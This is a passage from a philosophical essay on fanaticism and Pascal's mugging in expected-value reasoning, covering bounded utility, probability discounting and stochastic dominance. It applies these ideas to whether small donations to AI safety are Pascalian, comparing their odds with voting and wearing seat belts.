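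He knows how absurd this sounds, but he doesn't trust people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are good reasons to distrust a feeling that a 1% chance is negligible, but they are weaker evidence that people misjudge a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

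Fanaticism has stranger consequences than the devil's last ticket. A fanatic can always find a series of prizes that grow so fast that a one-in-two chance of the first is better than some sure good, a one-in-four chance of the second is better than a certainty of the first, a one-in-eight chance of the third is better than a certainty of the second, and so on. To a fanatic, a game that pays these prizes with those chances is better than any prize it can pay. A fanatic who had just played would therefore swap her winnings, whatever they were, for another go, even though the second go is no better than the first.

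A fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good for certain, since an infinite good is better than whatever finite prize would have persuaded her to take the same gamble. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible, and who have the resources to build a finite utopia. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value instead, and would keep looking until they were completely certain that it couldn't be found.

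### Why ordinary caution does not stop the chain

The usual kinds of risk aversion don't justify refusing these trades. Buchak's cautious donor, for example, squares probabilities. Each trade still multiplies the value of her ticket by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98, compared with 9.99 for a risk-neutral donor, so she accepts every one.

Diminishing returns can make the woman stop trading. If her utility rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in years, a ticket for 10ⁿ years is worth about n × 0.999ⁿ. This value peaks at around 1,000 trades, so she stops there, with a 37% chance of surviving the night. But the devil can persuade her to continue by making the prizes grow faster. If each trade doubles the number of zeros, it also doubles her utility for a 0.1% cut in probability. To be sure of stopping, she needs utility with an upper limit or a rule that ignores small chances.

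### A ceiling on value

Let the utility of N good lives be N / (N + 1 million), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A billion lives have a utility slightly above 0.999. Every prize has a utility below 1, so a 99.9% chance of any prize is worth less than a billion lives for certain, which gives the donor a principled reason to refuse the devil.

The drawback of the donor's approach appears at ordinary odds. Wilkinson compares a sure good with a 90% chance of twice as much. With one life at stake, she takes the gamble, which is worth almost 1.8 times as much to her. With a billion lives at stake, she takes the sure option, which is worth 0.999 to her, while the gamble is worth only 0.900. Wilkinson objects that the two choices have the same structure and that a life is worth as much in the second as in the first.

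Her choice also depends on people she can't affect. Suppose a trillion good lives exist in a distant galaxy whatever she does. Adding one or two billion to that total moves her only a short way along the curve, so she is almost risk-neutral again and takes the gamble. She would therefore need to know how life went in that galaxy before she could decide. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because the same reasoning would make research into ancient Egypt relevant to choices that have nothing to do with Egypt.

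A ceiling doesn't prevent bets on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was as good as the present. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if a conspiracy had hidden a terrible past. If the historians are right, the world is already so close to the ceiling that the benefit to everyone hardly counts. The donor may therefore choose the policy that depends on the conspiracy theory.

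*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes a version that avoids the Egyptology objection. It caps the utility of nearby events and the utility of distant events separately, then adds the two. Distant lives then have no effect on how to rank local gambles. But once a distant galaxy has enough good lives, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here, so where people live matters even if their lives are equally good.

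A donor who is unsure whether value has a ceiling can't avoid fanaticism by averaging across moral theories. Suppose she treats moral uncertainty like any other kind and gives each theory's utilities some positive weight. If even one theory puts no ceiling on value, the weighted sum has no ceiling either, so she must act like a fanatic, however little weight she gives that theory. She can avoid this by acting only on the theory she thinks most likely, but then she ignores what all the others imply.

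### Treating small chances as zero

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it.

Smith argues that decision rules have to allow a margin of error, because people can't work out probabilities with unlimited precision. Every theory lets us ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, so it should also let us ignore outcomes whose probability is within the margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a margin of its own. If we may ignore anything below a threshold, we may also ignore anything below twice the threshold, then three times, and eventually everything. He adds that Smith seems to favour a threshold that varies with the gamble. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, the threshold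 can be set below the probability of the least likely outcome, and then it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

Monton argues that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-billion bet to pay off. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life, but he says that countless people make moral decisions, and if all of them take good long shots, some will succeed. This reply is fair when the bets are independent, but weaker when everyone is betting on the same event, such as human extinction.

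Discounting has three further difficulties. One is deciding where to put the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the woman accepts 13,808 of the devil's trades and refuses the next. By then she is almost certain to die, so the rule has hardly protected her. The threshold also makes a tiny difference in odds matter more than any prize. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it.

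Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold also makes the result depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below it. Someone who lists them separately would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas remove this dependence by discounting the best outcomes whose combined probability is below the threshold, and likewise the worst. The problem of the threshold remains. The Donor Compass setting for distrusting the top 2.5% of results is similar, but applies only to the best outcomes.

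Finally, discounting can make a person indifferent to an obvious improvement. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives the example of someone about to fire a missile at an asteroid, with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting it. She is offered a reward for succeeding, which she can accept or decline. If she treats success as impossible, the reward makes no difference to her. She could add a rule against choosing dominated options, but suppose she is also offered a free choice between two launchers, with chances of one in a billion and one in two billion. To pick the better one, she has to compare probabilities she has agreed to ignore. If she may use them to choose a launcher, it is hard to see why she shouldn't use them to decide whether to fire.

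### When the evidence runs out

Hayley Clatterbuck, who wrote the Rethink Priorities article, thinks these objections are strongest when the small probability is a known chance. A fair roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12, and nobody disputes what that means. The probability that a mugger has magic powers instead expresses a person's uncertainty about what the world is like, and no mechanism gives such powers to one mugger in every quadrillion.

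Her defence of rounding down applies to uncertainty of this second kind. A donor may have good grounds for thinking that something is very unlikely, but evidence too imprecise to tell whether its probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Clatterbuck argues that the donor may then sometimes treat the probability as zero. The threshold isn't arbitrary, because it lies where the donor's evidence stops distinguishing between probabilities. The principles of rational choice stay the same below it, but the donor is less able to apply them.

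This is the most plausible form of discounting, since it explains why the mugger deserves a different answer from the person with the missile, whose odds come from a known mechanism. But it doesn't resolve the devil's paradox, in which every chance is known exactly. It also isn't obvious that vague evidence supports a probability of zero. If the probability could be anywhere between zero and one in a billion, one in two billion fits the evidence just as well, and with enough at stake, the choice between zero and one in two billion determines what to do.

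### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

The philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a middle position in *Exceeding Expectations*. He drops the requirement to maximise expected value and keeps only the rule against choosing stochastically dominated options. A donor's uncertainty about the rest of the world makes this rule much stricter, as the earlier choice between saving one life for certain and a 10% chance of saving 20 showed. Without that uncertainty, the rule seems far too weak because it allows extreme caution. A donor could save one person for certain rather than take a 99.9% chance of saving ten, because the gamble might save nobody and so doesn't dominate the safe option.

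Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to her choice, the total typically differs from the central estimate by 10,000 lives in either direction, and that larger differences are exponentially rarer. She can save one life for certain or take one of two gambles that each save two lives in expectation. The table shows how much each option raises the chance, in chances per million, that the total reaches a given level.

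| Level of total good | One life for certain | 1-in-1,000 chance of 2,000 lives | 1-in-a-billion chance of 2 billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 lives below the central estimate | 6.8 | 12.3 | 0.0001 |
| Central estimate | 50 | 91 | 0.0005 |
| 20,000 lives above it | 6.8 | 15 | 0.0009 |
| 1 million lives above it | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.001 |

The 1-in-1,000 gamble beats the sure life at every level, including those not shown. It therefore dominates, and she has to take it however cautious she is. The one-in-a-billion gamble is better only at levels the world would otherwise almost never reach, and far worse at every ordinary level, so she may refuse it.

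A bigger prize wouldn't change this, because a one-in-a-billion gamble can't add more than one in a billion to the chance of reaching any level of value. In this model, a gamble can dominate a sure good only if the typical uncertainty about the rest of the world is at least about as large as the sure good divided by the chance of winning. If the sure good is one life, that uncertainty must be about 1,000 lives or more for a 1-in-1,000 chance, and about a billion or more for a one-in-a-billion chance. Tarsney's rule thus requires something close to risk neutrality for ordinary gambles and leaves extreme ones optional, without anybody having to choose a threshold.

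Where the line falls depends on how uncertain a reasonable person should be. Tarsney argues that she should be very uncertain, because nobody knows how many inhabited planets the universe contains. Wilkinson reports that, on this basis, dominance would settle many choices even at odds of one in a billion, and probably at much longer odds. People who reject fanaticism may therefore still have to take many bets that look fanatical.

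### A choice that research would always reverse

Wilkinson uses the same result in his strongest argument for fanaticism. Suppose a donor prefers one life for certain to the 1-in-1,000 gamble whenever she knows how much good the rest of the world contains. Her only uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. If that uncertainty is as wide as in the table, the gamble dominates and she must take it. But she could spend years on research until she knew exactly how good life in the Indus Valley had been, and whatever she discovered, she would prefer the one life for certain.

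She therefore has to take the gamble now, although she knows she would reject it whatever she discovered. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational. He proves that anyone who denies fanaticism will face such a case for some gamble, unless their choices depend on what actually happened in the Indus Valley, which he also finds absurd.

Russell shows that fanatics have the same problem. If the game that is better than any prize it can pay is compared with a second, independent game whose prizes are all slightly larger, the second game is better. But if the fanatic finds out what the second game will pay, she will prefer the first, because the first is better than any single finite prize. So she too makes a choice knowing that she would reverse it whatever she found out. If that is irrational, it counts against fanaticism as well.

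He has a similar reply to the idea that distant lives should never affect a choice. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and lottery W creates two lives if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each possible outcome is one life fewer (one, three, seven and so on). W is clearly better than either. If distant lives don't matter, W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

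Russell then uses one extra coin to link X and Y. If it lands heads, X and Y have the results below. If it lands tails, they swap those results.

| First heads on flip | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

X and Y each still have a 50% chance of creating one life, a 25% chance of creating three and a 12.5% chance of creating seven. Yet together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so the pair can't be worse than those two copies. If the number of lives is all that matters, either distant lives sometimes affect which gamble is better or stochastic dominance is false.

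A defender of fanaticism can limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, where it causes no contradiction and still supports her view. Russell admits that the limited principle may be true, but asks what reason we have to believe it that isn't also a reason to believe the general principle, which fails. He points out that a defender of bounded utility can keep several of the general principles that a fanatic has to restrict, although bounded utility has oddities of its own. He thinks it is too early to be confident in any of these views, and he doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false.

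I think Russell's replies remove most of the force of Wilkinson's two best arguments. But the devil's trades still pose a problem, and they involve no infinite games.

Tarsney's position avoids the dilemma by leaving some options unranked. Russell calls its rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because it ranks an extreme gamble neither above nor below the safe option. A post summarizing Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* reports that he later argued against firm opponents of fanaticism too, because their view conflicts with extremely plausible principles. He recommends permissivism, which allows a person's preferences to be incomplete and requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. On this view, if two donors know the same facts and care about the same outcomes, one may fund an extreme long shot and the other may refuse without either making a mistake.

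## A vote, a safety rule and an AI safety donation: where Pascalian reasoning begins

Critics of AI safety sometimes compare it to Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Cohen describes con artists who claim to be aliens in need of help, then turns to people who say that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon. Defenders usually answer that an AI catastrophe isn't improbable. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair, and people don't need special philosophy to reason about something that common.

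Thornley thinks both sides are wrong. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. Similarly, a high probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't show that a donor can do anything about it.

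He thinks the critics are wrong because the chance that any one person averts the catastrophe is "high, or at least high enough". He argues that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is much weaker than his reply to the defenders, because he gives no figure and hundreds of millions of people are about as close to a president as his readers are.

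One commenter replied that people who cite a high probability of doom are usually discussing what society should do, not what one person should do. Thornley accepted that the argument works for society, since few people doubt that a government could greatly reduce a large risk. For an individual, he thought the missing premise was far too doubtful to leave unstated. Whether it holds for a donor depends on the probabilities involved, and people already act on some very small ones.

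### Votes and seat belts

A vote decides a US presidential election only if the voter's state is necessary for victory in the electoral college and the vote in that state is otherwise tied. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probabilities of these two conditions for each state, using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. The average voter had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the result. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about one in 10 million. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) reported a chance of one in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, and one in a billion or less in some states that weren't close.

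Toby Ord has a short proof that such chances can't be much smaller than one in the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion. According to *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), it applies to elections without an electoral college and assumes only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares have a single peak. The reason is easy to see. Suppose *n* other people vote and the underdog has a chance *q* of winning. If the peak is on the favourite's side, no result in which the underdog wins is more likely than a tie. There are about *n*/2 such results and their probabilities add up to *q*, so:

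chance of a tie ≥ q ÷ (n/2) = 2q/n

With 10 million voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning, a vote has at least a 1 in 50 million chance of being decisive. If the peak is on the underdog's side, the same reasoning about the favourite's wins gives a higher minimum.

Voting at these odds can still be worthwhile for someone who cares about other people. If the better president is worth $100 more to each of 340 million Americans, the total benefit is $34 billion, and a one-in-60-million chance of securing it is worth about $570. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to matter but increases the number of people who benefit, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

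People take precautions at similar odds. In "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", Gregory Lewis estimates that someone who crosses a road without looking has about an eight in a million chance of being injured. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure at no more than one per million flights. Airlines still train pilots in simulators to handle engine failure, and pilots plan for it before take-off. Buildings collapse perhaps once per million years of use. Lewis concludes that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is one in a million or higher.

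Some of Lewis's figures are baseline risks, and Thornley would say those are the wrong ones to compare. But Lewis also points out that a pilot who skipped one briefing would probably fly safely anyway. Each precaution therefore averts far less than one crash per million flights, yet people still admire the pilot who prepares.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* has an example with even longer odds. A 500-mile drive carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, so wearing a seat belt for one mile has about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a death.

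The table compares these acts with gifts to AI safety, assuming each basis point of risk reduction costs the usual $100 million to $1 billion.

| Act | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Giving $1 billion to AI safety | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Looking before crossing a road | 1 in 125,000 |
| Voting for president in New Hampshire, 2016 | 1 in 1 million |
| Giving $1 million to AI safety | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
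| Voting for president, US average, 2008 | 1 in 60 million |
| Wearing a seat belt for one mile | about 1 in 1 billion |
| Giving $1,000 to AI safety | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 billion |

A donor would have to give between $17,000 and $170,000 to have the same chance of averting a catastrophe as the average voter had of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The odds for a $1,000 gift are closer to those of needing a seat belt on a short trip, which is only mildly reassuring because people wear seat belts on short trips mostly out of habit. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* puts the chance for a $10,000 gift at one in ten billion and concedes that few ordinary decisions offer a precedent for acting on odds that low. Brennan, who defends AI safety, thinks that people can reason fairly well about chances of one in 10,000 but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion.

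### Three grants and four possible lines

The first of three example grants is a $1,000 gift to AI safety. The second is $36 million, the size of Redwood Research's grant, and has between a 1 in 280,000 and a 1 in 28,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The third gives $1 million to a speculative project that, by the applicant's own guess, has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction. Spending that $1 million on mosquito nets would save 200 people, at $5,000 per life. The speculative project can match that only if at least 2 trillion lives are at stake, so its case depends entirely on future people.

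The table shows which grants count as Pascalian under four proposed tests.

| Test for a grant that isn't Pascalian | $1,000 gift | $36 million grant | Speculative project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance of success is at least one in a million | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Its probability rests on evidence | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails |
| No more probable route leads to the same good | Passes | Passes | Fails |
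| It is worth funding for people alive today | Passes | Passes | Fails |

### A fixed threshold

Lewis suggests that the worry doesn't arise for probabilities above one in a million, but he leaves open where it starts. He says that one in 10 billion seems reasonably Pascalian. A donor who made it a rule to ignore probabilities below one in a million would reject the $1,000 gift and, in most of the United States, wouldn't vote. Lewis notes that such a rule would make it hard to justify voting in any election with more than about 10 million voters.

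The rule also treats the $1,000 gift and the speculative project alike, because a threshold doesn't take cost into account. At $1 billion per basis point, both have exactly one chance in 10 billion of success, although the project costs a thousand times as much.

The rule's worst problem is deciding what to measure. If a million people each give $1,000, every gift falls far below the threshold, but the combined $1 billion has between one chance in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of averting the catastrophe. Each gift therefore fails the rule's test, although the total passes. Lewis finds the same problem with crossing the road. A stricter threshold would let someone ignore the eight-in-a-million risk each time, but a person who never looked would have about a 16% chance of injury over 60 years of daily crossings. A single risk can also be divided into parts that all fall below the threshold. *Summary*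 gives Kosonen's example of extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055, which is far too unlikely to meet any sensible threshold, and the same is true of every other day.

A commenter on Thornley's post argues, as Kosonen does in her example of the asteroid defence systems, that a tiny chance is no reason not to act when many small actions together change the risk significantly.

Lewis suggests a repair along these lines, under which a risk is worth considering if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. The $1,000 gift then passes because it can be counted as part of the field's spending. But the speculative applicant can also ask for his project to be counted with others like it. Ten thousand such projects would together have about one chance in a million and would cost $10 billion. At the usual prices, that money would buy 10 to 100 basis points of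 risk reduction, or at least one chance in 1,000. The price would probably rise before anyone had spent that much, but it would have to rise a thousandfold to make the speculative projects competitive. His project is bad because it costs too much for the chance it offers, and adding up the probabilities doesn't show that.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the odds may be too long for one donor even if they are reasonable for society. They are inclined to trust the judgement about society and to attribute the conflict to people's poor intuitions about very small numbers. A donor could reject this on the grounds that she controls only her own gift.

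### Evidence or invention

A commenter on "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" proposes that a tiny probability is Pascalian only if somebody has more or less made it up. If voting is worthwhile in an election among a million people, he argues, it should also be worthwhile among a trillion, since the benefit grows as fast as the chance of changing the result shrinks. The reasoning doesn't become silly at any particular number of voters, because everyone understands how elections work.

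Even for elections, the smallest probability estimates have little evidence behind them. Readers of Gelman's post objected that fraud, hacking or a disputed recount was far more likely than one vote to settle a close election. He replied that one vote can also trigger the recount, and that a small chance of such events hardly changes a probability of one in a million. He considered that figure solid because it also follows from counting the realistic results in a state. But he agreed that the one-in-a-billion figures were speculative and depended on the model.

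The $1,000 gift has a similar chance of success, but for a different reason. The gift's chance is the probability that $1 billion spent on AI safety averts a catastrophe, multiplied by the gift's share of that $1 billion. The first number is a guess of between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and the second is exactly one in a million. So the only number that has to be guessed isn't tiny. For the speculative project, the guess itself is one in 10 billion, and nobody could tell it from one in a trillion.

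So this test gives the small gift and the large grant the same result, as it should, since both depend on the same guess about what the money does. But neither clearly passes. Another commenter on Lewis's post said he had good bounds on the risks of flying and voting, but none on the chance that a year of his own AI safety research would prevent a catastrophe. His estimate would have about five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the result could be off by a factor of 100,000.

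Lewis, replying to the proposal, agreed that poor evidence matters but preferred to lower the estimate to account for it, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then take the result at face value. This seems better than a separate category for invented numbers, because evidence comes in degrees, but the donor still has to decide how much to lower the estimate.

Good evidence doesn't make a project worth funding either. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* puts the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits Earth in the next century at about one in 150 million. It assumes that an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and that advance warning would lower this chance by a twentieth. On these figures, spending up to $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids would have a one in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction. Astronomy supports the estimate of an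 impact well, but the 1% and the one-twentieth are judgements. Even with perfect evidence for all three, a donor who cared only about people alive today would do far better to buy bed nets.

### A more probable route to the same good

Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's mugging, rejects the kind of reasoning that critics attribute to AI safety. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he says he refuses to multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts when thinking about existential risk. He thinks people who plan their lives around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff are almost certainly doomed in practice. He argues that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, something else should have a larger chance of an equally large effect, and people should work on that instead.

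He applies this to whole lines of work, not to individual dollars. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has a very small chance of making the difference, and he doesn't count that as Pascal's wager. The effort would be one only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working and its supporters used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of alternatives. This is the most sensible way to decide what to measure. A donor asks whether the field as a whole has a reasonable chance, then compares what an extra dollar does in different parts of it.

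The speculative project clearly fails, because an ordinary AI safety grant of the same $1 million has between a one in 10 million and a one in a million chance of preventing the same catastrophe, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the project's chance. The $1,000 gift passes if no other work against extinction offers a better chance per dollar. Cohen would similarly tell his con artist that he wants to keep his money in case a real alien turns up.

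The test has two gaps. It compares only projects that aim at the same good, so it can't help Evie choose between extinction work and nets. It also depends on better options being available. If every way of preventing extinction had one chance in 10 billion of working, the speculative project would pass because no alternative was better. Yudkowsky expects some projects to have chances that are neither tiny nor large, but that is a belief about the present state of the world and could be false. At the top of the usual price range, $1 billion of AI safety spending has only one chance in 10,000 of averting a catastrophe, the same figure he gives as an example of odds not worth chasing.

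### Counting only people alive today

A donor can also check whether the grant is still worth making when only people alive today count. At the usual prices, the $1,000 gift saves 0.8 to 8 present lives in expectation, compared with 0.2 if it goes to nets. The $36 million grant saves about 29,000 to 290,000, compared with 7,200 for nets. The speculative project saves 0.8 lives for $1 million, compared with 200 for nets.

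This test is the most useful of the four in practice because it prevents an applicant from winning by exaggerating the size of the future. But it doesn't stop every mugger. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill all 8 billion people alive unless he gets five dollars. Five dollars' worth of nets saves 0.001 lives, so a donor should pay him if she thinks the chance that paying would save everyone is greater than one in 8 trillion. She needs another reason to dismiss him, and the obvious one is that she has no evidence for even that tiny chance.

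The test can also exclude too much. A project that would do little for people alive today but had a 10% chance of preventing extinction in 200 years would fail it, even though a 10% chance is too high to count as Pascalian. Failing the test is therefore not enough to reject a project, but it is a reason to check how small the probability is and where the estimate came from.

### If the numbers are invented

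A sceptic can accept this arithmetic but object to the figures that go into it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of AI extinction risk are guesses in numerical form. No past event resembles extinction by AI, whereas insurers can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers. Nor does anyone have a theory of how AI will develop comparable to the one that lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

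We also can't tell whose estimate to trust from a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet with a standard logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better, and with the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.

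Donors have an even harder problem, because they need to know how much a grant lowers the risk as well as how large the risk is. A commenter on the essay asked what the risk would be without any safety work. AI companies make their systems more controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask, so it isn't clear what a donor should compare her grant with. When an estimate says that $1,000 has one chance in a billion of averting a catastrophe, someone has divided a rough guess by a large number, and the result is less precise than it looks.

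Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about governments, which owe the public a justification when they restrict people's freedom. They allow that forecasts may help private decision makers, and a donor spending her own money has less to justify. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that putting probabilities on rare or unique events is useful and can help policymakers too.

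Sceptics can also invent numbers. Yudkowsky recounts how Enrico Fermi dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility". When another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Yudkowsky sees no physical reason for a figure that low, and suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent or one in 10,000 if he had foreseen the reply. People who call AI safety a Pascal's mugging because a donor's chance of making a difference is negligible are also estimating a probability, and they usually explain their estimate even less than the donor does.

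The sceptic's objection still matters a great deal, because the case for AI safety based on present lives has little room for error. A donation to AI safety beats nets only if lowering the risk by a basis point costs less than $4 billion, which is 4 to 40 times the usual price. Specialists and superforecasters disagree by a larger factor than that about the size of the risk alone. A donor who counts only people alive today and believes the true price is $10 billion should buy nets, because they save more lives per dollar. She doesn't need a rule against tiny probabilities to conclude this.
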